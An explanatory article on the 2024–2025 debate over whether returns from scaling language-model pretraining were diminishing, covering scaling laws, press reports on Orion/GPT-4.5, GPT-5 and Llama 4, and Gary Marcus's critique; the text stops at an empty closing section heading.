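# The pretraining slowdown debate of 2024–2025 and how AI-risk advocates and accelerationists read it

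## What pretraining and scaling laws are, and who was arguing

The pretraining slowdown debate is about how AI systems improve, and what follows if one way of improving them stops working. Between 2020 and 2024 the developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, got better models mainly by using more computation and more text in pretraining, the first stage of training. In November 2024 several news outlets, citing unnamed employees, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting smaller improvements from this than they had expected. Sceptics of the technology felt vindicated. People who warn about AI risk, people who want AI built faster, and the companies themselves each read the news differently, and soon they were also arguing over whether the others had quietly changed their claims. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "scaling"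 and "diminishing returns" in different senses.

### How developers make a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers feed the model a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large model) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens.

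The usual measure of error is the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token. No model can reach a loss of 0, because that would require predicting every token with certainty, and text is not fully predictable.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The model has learned a great deal about the world but is awkward to use, because it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training covers all the training after that. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) divides a model's life into pretraining, post-training and deployment. His post-training stage includes methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers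 and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. For years, post-training used little computation compared with pretraining.

Reasoning models changed the purpose of post-training. To train them, the developer gives the model problems, mostly in mathematics and code, whose answers a program can check. The model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps and then an answer, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI announced the first widely known example, o1, in September 2024, two months before the slowdown reports. Its launch chart had two panels. One showed accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition rising with the amount of RL, and the other showed accuracy rising with the amount of computation the model used on each question.

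Inference scaling, or test-time compute, means using more computation when a model answers a question. The model can use it to work through a longer chain of steps or to make many attempts, from which the system picks one. Ord points out that a user can devote a thousand times more computation to a hard mathematics problem than to an easy question, whereas a bigger base model uses more on every question. The method helps most on tasks where someone can verify the solution and on tasks that take people a long time. Developers can also let a model think at length, keep the good results and train the next model on them. This computation is both inference and training, and people on different sides of the debate have classified it differently.

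### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the practice of building ever larger models its numbers. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as any of three quantities grew, provided the other two were not holding it back:

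$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, and *C* is the computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *N*<sub>c</sub>, *D*<sub>c</sub> and *C*<sub>c</sub> are constants that depend on how text is split into tokens. The formula for computation assumes that the developer splits it optimally between a larger model and more data. These curves are power laws, which appear as straight lines when both axes are logarithmic. Doubling the parameters lowers loss by about 5%, and the shape of the network has little effect. A developer could therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model from cheap ones.

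Kaplan and colleagues also advised on the split. With ten times the computation, make the model about five times larger and the data about twice as large. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models and fitted the loss with one formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}, \qquad E = 1.69,\; A = 406.4,\; B = 410.7$$

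*E* is the loss that no model could avoid, because part of the text is unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little data. Since training takes roughly *C* = 6*ND* operations, one can calculate which split between model size and data gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The two should grow in about equal proportion, so with four times the computation, both the model and the data should double. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, the model that gave the 2022 law its everyday name. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, and used about the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

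The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only minimises loss for a given training budget. Developers often train a small model far past that ratio because it is cheap to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's paper to its fixed training schedule and very small models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) found that the Chinchilla formula comes close to Kaplan's recommendation if one restricts it to models of Kaplan's size and leaves out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. The measured slope therefore depends on the range of model sizes studied. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model and warns against reading it as a universal theorem. There is no settled explanation of why loss follows a power law,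 as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes. Researchers are also still proposing better formulas, and *Skaling* (2026) reports closer fits than Chinchilla's on several collections of training runs.

### What ten times the computation buys

Kaplan's exponent for computation is 0.050, so ten times the computation multiplies loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes roughly a million times as much computation (2<sup>20</sup>). Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) made this figure well known, and he added on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a second halving would require another millionfold increase.

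The figure is right for the 2020 formula, but it is sensitive to the exponent. With the exponent of 0.057 from Kaplan and colleagues' unadjusted fit, halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the computation. The Chinchilla formula makes a bigger difference because only the part of the loss above a floor can shrink. With the best split between model size and data, that part shrinks as *C*<sup>−0.15</sup>, so ten times the computation removes about 30% of it, and halving it takes about 90 times. For Chinchilla's own size and data, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is above the floor. Ten times the computation would lower the total to about 1.86, or by 4%, and no amount of computation could halve it. The same training run can therefore look like a 4% gain or a 30% gain, depending on whether the floor is counted.

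With the arithmetic in hand, "diminishing returns" comes apart into three different complaints.

Under any power law, each further gain takes a multiple of the computation used for the one before, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their scaling laws implied diminishing returns. By the Forethought essay's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 used about 4×10<sup>21</sup>, 3×10<sup>23</sup> and 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so each took some 70 times the computation of its predecessor. On Kaplan's exponent, a 70-fold increase cuts loss by about 19%. Returns were therefore already diminishing in this sense during the years when new models impressed people. Ord calls this pattern "poor but predictable scaling". In November 2024, an economist on Econlib, an economics website, wrote that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks and then reads a hundred more will not know ten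 times as much economics, and perhaps not even twice as much.

A *shortfall* occurs when a training run ends with a higher loss than its developer predicted from smaller runs. This wouldn't refute the 2020 scaling-law paper, because Kaplan and colleagues expected their straight lines to level off. They recommended increasing data so slowly as models grew that, at around 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, their formula for computation would predict a lower loss than their formula for data allowed. Training a model of that size would take near 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, which is less than GPT-4 used. Chinchilla eases this contradiction by using more data for a given model size, but it requires far more text. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with a trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion needs 216 trillion. A developer who cannot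 find that much good text and enlarges only the model will get disappointing results even if the formula is exactly right. Ord allows for this case when he writes that the laws may still hold while developers lose the ability to exploit them by rapidly scaling pretraining.

Pretraining can be *poor value* even when the loss falls on schedule, if the better model is not worth what it cost. Scaling laws don't predict this, because it depends on what customers will pay and what else the same chips could do. The Forethought essay argues that financial returns could scale much better than loss does, since paying a thousand times more for a slightly more accurate model may be sensible if it can replace far more labour. But a larger base model is a poor investment if the developer would gain more by using the same computation for RL or inference.

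The newsletter article *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* summarized the employees behind the November 2024 reports as saying that new models had fallen short of expectations. Any of the three complaints could have led them to say this. Which one did is an empirical question, and a hard one, because the employees were judging what models could do, while the scaling laws describe loss.

### From lower loss to useful ability

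Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would keep improving performance on real tasks, and suggested that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described a similar mismatch as the central oddity of such systems, since developers can forecast a model's average error well but not which particular skills it will have.

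One reason is that loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that some tokens matter more than others for any given ability, but the average weights them all equally. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay first published in 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern compares a model that always matches "he" or "she" to the right person with one that guesses at random. The first model's average error is lower by less than 0.02 bits per character, so a difference that readers would easily notice barely changes the loss. Gwern concludes that the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable, because predicting what remains by then takes reasoning. That may be true, but Gwern also concedes that a larger model might instead use its extra capacity for rare facts and surface detail.

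Another reason is how tests score answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about 60%, so steady improvement on each step looks like a sudden jump in the score. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Critics replied that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), less strict metrics smooth out some of the jumps, but others remain.

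Evidence on how closely pretraining loss tracks ability is mixed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models of different sizes, with different ways of stretching limited data, all fell on a single curve when their performance on later tasks was plotted against loss. But on the hardest benchmarks, performance was scored by how well the model predicted the correct answer's text, which is itself a kind of loss, so some of the agreement is to be expected. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that after further training, models with lower pretraining loss usually did better but sometimes did worse. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports one finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and another that loss does track ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

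That last condition matters here because a company that has run short of fresh web text is changing its training recipe. Lower loss is a good sign within one recipe, but across recipes it has no fixed relationship to usefulness. An 11% cut in loss might bring a new skill or nothing that a user would notice, and the scaling laws cannot predict which.

### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis goes beyond the measured scaling laws to predict that more computation and data, with few new ideas, will take present methods to general intelligence. In the strong form that Gwern describes in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its data. Gwern attributed this belief to OpenAI, and in particular to Ilya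 Sutskever and Dario Amodei, then two of its leading researchers. DeepMind, by contrast, held what Gwern calls the weak form, in which people still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece can then scale.

The strong hypothesis requires two assumptions beyond the laws themselves. The curve has to continue far enough before money, chips or text run out, and a low enough loss has to require general intelligence. Gwern defends the second by arguing that text is full of logic, causes and other people's intentions, so a program that predicts it as well as a person does must in some sense understand those things. He found this argument logically impeccable but still had trouble being convinced by it, because the text or computation needed might exceed anything available. Few researchers were convinced either. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, his follow-up two years later,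 recalls that the consensus on GPT-3 in 2020 was that a hundredfold increase in size had produced moderate gains at colossal expense.

Adherents of the scaling hypothesis did not always say whether it concerned pretraining alone or computation of any kind. In the essay, Gwern already imagined a giant pretrained model as the backbone of an RL system that practised thousands of tasks, including coding. But from 2020 to 2023 companies actually scaled pretraining, as Amodei himself wrote in January 2025, and most onlookers came to use "scaling" to mean only that. Someone who hears that pretraining has slowed can therefore conclude in good faith that the hypothesis has failed, and a believer can sincerely reply that it has not yet been tested.

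### The people in the argument

AI-risk advocates hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future, and they argue for precautions such as safety research, outside testing, regulation or a pause. Opponents call them "doomers". The advocates differ widely on timing. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, gives 2038 as his median year for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is known for short forecasts, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, with a range that extends past 2050. The advocates' concern applies to powerful AI however it is built, but some of the rules meant to address it depend more on pretraining. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP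 of training computation as a sign of systemic risk.

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most precautionary rules. The label comes from "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, an online movement that emerged around 2022. The physicist Guillaume Verdon was one of its founders, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has been its best-known ally. Accelerationists argue that delay also harms people, because cures arrive later and economic growth is lost, and that safety rules mostly protect large incumbents or help China. They overlap with investors and AI companies, but the groups are distinct. A company that sells AI has commercial reasons to deny a slowdown, whatever its staff think about regulation.

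Sceptics doubt that scaling present methods leads to general intelligence. The most persistent is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was already writing in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. Some sceptics still expect much from the models. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI-risk advocates write, predicted that people would make wonderful things with larger models, but that the models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. The economist on Econlib expected AI to transform the economy eventually and doubted only that it would happen quickly. He wrote that whether a slowdown was good news depended on how much weight one put on the risks of superintelligence.

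A last group thinks advocates and accelerationists share the same ideological roots. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a cluster of ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that both camps inherit from this cluster the conviction that machine superintelligence is coming and will decide humanity's fate, and that this conviction leads both to draw money and attention away from the harm that existing systems do to existing people. Ord, from the other side, sees part of the same resemblance. He writes in *Broad Timelines* that "AI boosters" and people worried about extinction both talk a great deal about short timelines. He thinks they do so because a transformation within a few years would matter enormously and has a decent chance of happening,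 even if neither group thinks it certain.

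## What was reported and released between November 2024 and August 2025

The debate began with three news reports in five days, all about models that nobody outside the companies could use yet. The reporters relied mostly on anonymous employees. Over the next nine months, the companies released some of the models, and people could compare them with the employees' descriptions.

### Three reports in five days

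On 9 November 2024 The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that OpenAI was changing its strategy because its GPT models were improving more slowly. The story concerned the model OpenAI was building to follow GPT-4, code-named Orion. Many people read about it second-hand, in pieces such as TechCrunch's same-day brief, *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024).

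Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, a newsletter article from the following week, reprinted passages that show some of the claims had better support than others. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he expected Orion to be significantly better than GPT-4. Employees who had used or tested Orion agreed that it beat earlier models, but they thought it improved on them by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some researchers believed it wasn't reliably better at certain tasks. The claim about coding came from a single employee, who thought Orion was better with language but might not beat earlier models at writing code.

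According to a summary of the report by the technology news site Dataconomy (2024), early testing put Orion at GPT-4's level after only 20% of its training. Dataconomy saw this as bad news, inferring that the other 80% would add little. The scaling laws partly support that inference. Finishing the run would multiply the computation used by five, which on Kaplan's exponent lowers loss by about 8%, compared with about 19% for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. So if the 20% figure is right, the laws roughly predict a smaller step than the last one, and people who expected another GPT-4-sized jump were expecting too much from this run.

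OpenAI researchers partly blamed a shortage of good training text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, the company had set up a "Foundations Team" under Nick Ryder to work on the problem, and had trained Orion partly on text generated by GPT-4 and o1. One employee worried that Orion would resemble those older models. The Information also reported that the industry was moving its effort to post-training, which might produce "a different type of scaling law" (reprinted in The Digital Insider's *OpenAI faces diminishing returns with latest AI model*).

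Reuters followed on 11 November with *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024). Its best-known on-the-record source was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, who said that the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "Plateaued" is the reporters' paraphrase of a less specific quotation, in which he said that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field was now back in an "age of wonder and discovery". Sutskever had left OpenAI in May 2024, months before Orion finished its initial round of training, so he was probably not describing that result. He had since founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which was working on an alternative way to scale pretraining that he declined to describe. He knew the subject very well, and he also had a commercial reason to think the existing approach had reached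 its limit.

The rest of the Reuters evidence was weaker than its reputation suggests. Hu and Tong cited three people for the delays and disappointing results. They also interviewed a dozen scientists, researchers and investors, but cited them for the view that the techniques behind o1 could reshape competition between the companies. The reporters also listed causes unrelated to diminishing returns, such as power shortages and hardware failures during runs on hundreds of chips.

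Bloomberg's report of 13 November was the most detailed and covered three companies. Two people said that Orion had missed OpenAI's desired performance. As of late summer it did badly on coding questions it had not seen in training, which two people put down partly to a lack of coding data. They did not consider it as big a step up as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. This is a harsher verdict than The Information's, which compared Orion's improvement with the larger jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had been putting Orion through post-training for months, and one person said it was still not good enough to release.

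Three people told Bloomberg that the next version of Google's Gemini was not living up to internal expectations. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company was pleased with its progress. Anthropic had promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus later that year, but by October outsiders noticed that the promise had been removed from some pages of its website. One of Bloomberg's sources said Anthropic had trained the model and found it better than the old Opus, but not by as much as it should have been, given its size and what it cost to build and run. Anthropic called the change to its website a marketing decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that week that there would be an Opus 3.5 "at some point". Anthropic never released it, and its next Opus was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

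It is hard to know how independently the three outlets confirmed the same story, because the same few OpenAI employees could have spoken to all of them. The Google and Anthropic claims are better evidence of a general problem because they came from different companies, but they were also the vaguest. Platformer pointed out that within a day of Bloomberg's report, Google released an experimental Gemini model that went straight to the top of a closely watched leaderboard.

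In December, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, in an opening carried by the news digest OODA Loop, that OpenAI had worked on Orion for more than 18 months and that Microsoft, its largest investor, had expected to see the model around the middle of 2024. OpenAI had made at least two large training runs, and new problems came up each time. The *Journal* also described a run in mid-2023 that tested a new design. It went so slowly that a full-sized version would have taken far too long and cost far too much. OpenAI's researchers then changed the design and looked for more varied data, which they felt the public internet could not supply.

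### Sutskever on the end of pretraining

On 13 December 2024 Sutskever accepted a prize at NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, for a paper he had co-written ten years earlier. There he predicted that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing while data does not, "because we have but one internet", according to Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024). He compared the data to fossil fuel, a finite resource, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*.

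The NeurIPS argument is that training text will run out, which differs from the November claim that results had already plateaued. It is consistent with the scaling laws, since the Chinchilla rule calls for more text with every larger model. How soon the text will run out is uncertain. The Digital Insider cited a June 2024 paper projecting that AI companies would use up the public stock of human-written text some time between 2026 and 2032, whereas Hu and Tong wrote that the easily accessible data was already gone. Both could be true, since public text is not always easy to get or worth having.

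Sutskever expected progress to continue by other routes. At NeurIPS he suggested that AI systems could generate new training data, or weigh several answers before choosing one, and said superintelligence would "obviously" come. He had described limits on the pace of scaling before 2024. In a clip published by STVP (2024), Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, he appears as OpenAI's chief scientist and explains that early scaling went quickly because companies already owned data centres that nobody was using for a single training run. Once they had reallocated those, he said, larger runs would need more time and new construction. In 2024, when SSI was raising money, he complained that people invoked the scaling hypothesis without asking what they were scaling.

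He returned to the theme in November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Patel titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In 2024 he had called the 2010s the age of scaling, but now he dated it from 2020 to 2025, with an age of research before and after. He explained more clearly this time that pretraining had attracted companies because it was a low-risk investment, as they knew that more data and computation would give them something. But the data was finite, he said, and computation was already so large that he did not believe another hundredfold increase would transform everything. He allowed that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining, though he was going by what people wrote on Twitter.

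Readers took this to mean that scaling was over, and Sutskever corrected them within days. On 28 November he wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing, according to an update to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The Decoder described this as walking back his comments, but it is compatible with what he told Patel, because he had doubted that scaling would be transformative, not that it would bring improvements.

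### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. In *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, Kahn (2025) cites two former employees who said that the company had originally meant the model to be GPT-5, and that it never improved enough across the board to justify that name. On release day, Altman warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks" because it was not a reasoning model.

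OpenAI's own account was more cheerful. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the company called it its "largest and best model for chat yet" and presented it as one of two lines of development, with bigger pretraining on one side and reasoning on the other. It claimed broader knowledge, fewer invented facts, better understanding of what users want, and more natural conversation. Testers preferred its answers to those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type. The scores that OpenAI published alongside compare it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

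| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
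| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every row. It made about 38% fewer errors on the science questions and 39% fewer on short factual questions, but only about 10% fewer on SWE-bench Verified. This is close to what the employees had described in November, a model clearly stronger on knowledge and language but not much stronger at code. One employee had doubted that it would beat earlier models at coding at all, which was too pessimistic, at least about the version that OpenAI released.

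Most of the disappointment came from the comparison with o3-mini, a small model with reasoning training that was already available and scored more than twice as high on competition mathematics. Kahn found early users reporting that GPT-4.5 also trailed o1 and R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on mathematics, coding and logic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the same week, seemed to be ahead too. Gary Marcus called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger". *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a review in the machine learning newsletter *The Batch*, was more positive. It described the coding results as mixed and highlighted a test of facts about public figures, on which GPT-4.5 answered 78% correctly, against 28% for GPT-4o and 55% for o1.

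OpenAI charged developers 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. It said at launch that it might not keep offering the model to developers because serving it took so much computation, and it withdrew the model from them in July 2025.

OpenAI also contradicted itself on launch day. Its announcement of GPT-4.5 ended with the claim that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities". But in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", that it brought no new frontier capabilities beyond those of the reasoning models, and that it scored below o1 and o3-mini on most tests of dangerous capability. Kahn noticed that OpenAI deleted the "not a frontier model" line hours later without explaining why. The card also included results from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI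 agents can manage. After seven days with an earlier version of the model, METR estimated that it could complete tasks of about 30 minutes half the time. METR's other quick tests placed it somewhere between GPT-4o and o1.

The release can be read as a success for pretraining but a poor product, and I think the scores support that reading better than they support calling it a "failure". But the gap between the two columns doesn't measure the effect of the larger training run alone, because OpenAI had also changed the model's architecture, used new post-training methods, and kept improving GPT-4o since its first release.

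### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's difficulty came later and got less attention in this debate, but it may be harder for believers in scale to explain. In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and said a much larger third model, Behemoth, was still in training. In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta was postponing Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough, and that some staff doubted the gain over earlier models justified a release. Meta had still not released Behemoth when GPT-5 came out in August.

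Meta's model was another very large one that its makers found underwhelming, even though the company had plenty of chips and money. It is weak evidence about scaling, though, because Meta also had management problems that could have caused the delay. In August 2025, a *Forbes* investigation described senior leaders who disagreed about the best way to pretrain models, teams with overlapping mandates, and people fighting for credit. The AI policy newsletter Transformer quoted the passage in *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*.

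### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, describing it in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) as "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". It was more a system of two models than a single larger one. For each request, a router chose between a standard model that answered directly and a "thinking" model that reasoned at length, and users could also request the thinking model by typing something like "think hard about this" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

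OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 84.2% on MMMU (questions that combine text and images), and that GPT-5 pro, a version with longer reasoning, scored 88.4% on GPQA. GPT-4.5 had scored 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified less than six months earlier. OpenAI charged developers $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, no more than for GPT-4o and a small fraction of the price of GPT-4.5.

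GPT-5's lead over rival products was small. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, *The Batch*'s review, compared its 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified with 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, and its 94.6% on AIME with 88.9% for OpenAI's earlier o3. In independent tests of abstract reasoning, it scored below some competitors. Even the coding lead is doubtful. According to a note under the Chinese version of OpenAI's announcement, the company ran only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, those it had validated on its own systems. On 477 tasks, a gap of 0.4 points is about two problems. If the 23 missing tasks were counted as failures, GPT-5's score would be about 71%.

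Much of the anger was about the launch. The router broke, usage limits were tight, and people disliked the new model's personality, so OpenAI restored GPT-4o and let users choose models by hand again. Altman admitted the company had "totally screwed up some things". OpenAI's business seems to have been strong up to that point. Fortune (2025) put its annualized revenue at $12 billion on launch day, double the figure at the start of the year.

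Transformer argued that GPT-5's name had done the most damage, because people had learned to expect each new GPT number to mean a much bigger model trained with far more computation. The newsletter judged that GPT-5 was not significantly bigger and would previously have been given a name like GPT-4.5. GPT-5's result on METR's measure of task length was in line with the existing trend. Transformer concluded that the public now believed AI was slowing down because of a product that had not involved a large increase in scale.

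If Transformer was right about the size, GPT-5 is almost no evidence of whether a much larger pretraining run would have worked, though it is some evidence of what OpenAI thought was worth selling. The company had sold a larger base model for five months at many times the price, but for its flagship it chose reasoning at a low price.

### Failed run or weak product

Testing whether Orion fell short of the scaling laws requires both the loss that OpenAI's smaller runs predicted for it and the loss it reached. No company published such a pair of numbers, and none of the reporters obtained one. Their sources talked about coding questions, evaluations and expectations, but nobody explained where the expectations came from. Google's "internal expectations" could have been a forecast from a scaling law or a manager's target for a launch.

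The sentence on Claude 3.5 Opus, which came from one person, is the closest to a claim about scaling. It combines two complaints. The first, that the model improved less than it should have for its size, suggests a shortfall. The second, that the improvement didn't justify the cost of building and running the model, would hold even if the loss had matched the forecast exactly. Anthropic could have shelved the model for either reason.

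OpenAI's trouble with coding data suggests yet another explanation, that the model saw too little code. Such a model will be bad at code even if its average loss follows the scaling curve, and the remedy is more code or, as it turned out, RL on coding problems. The *Journal*'s account of sluggish runs and new problems suggests engineering difficulties. If a design trains badly, the resulting model is worse than predicted, and outsiders can't tell this apart from a scaling law that has stopped working.

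The release of GPT-4.5 did not clear this up. The employees who talked in November had used a model that was still in post-training, and OpenAI released it after several more months of post-training. OpenAI never released the base model by itself, so nobody outside the company could check how good the pretraining run had been.

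## The critics' case that scaling failed and its believers changed the subject

On 9 November 2024, the day The Information published its report on Orion, Gary Marcus wrote in *CONFIRMED*, without waiting for OpenAI's loss figures, that language models had reached the point of diminishing returns he had been warning about for years. The journalist Garrison Lovely covered the same news in The Obsolete Newsletter, then added a correction crediting Marcus with the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall". The phrase had spread so widely that Lovely had not realised it started with one person.

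When GPT-5 came out, Marcus explained in *GPT-5* that by "hitting a wall" he meant real progress on some dimensions and none on others, not that language models would stop improving. He thinks certain faults come from the kind of system a language model is, so making it larger will not remove them.

### Why Marcus thinks scale cannot remove the faults

The argument goes back to a 1998 experiment that Marcus described to Leah Hoffmann in the magazine interview *Not on the Best Path*. He trained a small neural network to output whatever number it received, using only even numbers written in binary. The network then copied new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones, which a person who understood the task would have copied just as easily. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so none of the training examples ended in 1.

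Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at interpolating, or handling cases that resemble their training data, and bad at extrapolating beyond it. He also uses the philosophical distinction between extension and intension. The extension of "even number" is the list of all even numbers, and its intension is what the phrase means. He thinks neural networks work only with the list, not the meaning.

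Modern language models are much larger, and their training text covers so much that few questions fall far outside it. Marcus thinks the old weakness remains and appears when a question does fall outside. For example, when someone slightly changes the familiar river-crossing puzzle, a model may give an answer that resembles the usual one but contains absurd steps. He also cites an October 2024 paper by six Apple researchers and an August 2025 study in which Arizona State University researchers described the models' step-by-step reasoning as "a brittle mirage" outside the range of their training.

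He makes a similar argument about hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. In *CONFIRMED* he wrote that they have no principled solution in systems that use only the statistics of language, with no explicit representation of facts and no explicit tools to reason over them. Pretraining makes this plausible, because a false sentence about an obscure subject can be just as probable as a true one. More text improves the model's guesses but doesn't give it a separate store of facts to check them against.

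Marcus had already made this case against the scaling laws in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He objected that Kaplan and colleagues had measured how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. He also argued that their laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He added that DeepMind and Google had already found that larger models became more fluent without becoming more truthful. As an example, he cited GPT-3's continuation of a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 wrote that the drinker died.

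His remedy is to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the older style of AI in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit representations. A rule such as *x* = *y* + 2 works for every value of *y*, including values nobody has tried. In 2022 he cited as evidence a competition to write programs that play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of 3 to 1.

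I think the claim that scale cannot cure hallucinations is much better supported than the claim that it does not help. GPT-4.5, a larger model with newer post-training, made far fewer errors than GPT-4o on short factual questions, though it still got more than a third of them wrong. Marcus's claim also covers only systems without explicit tools. A chatbot that searches the web or runs a program to do its arithmetic has tools of a kind, so Marcus can count its success as support for hybrid systems. He does this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's Nobel-winning program for predicting protein structures, which he calls neurosymbolic. That description is fair, but it makes his position hard to test against products that combine neural networks with symbolic tools.

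### The evidence that returns had diminished

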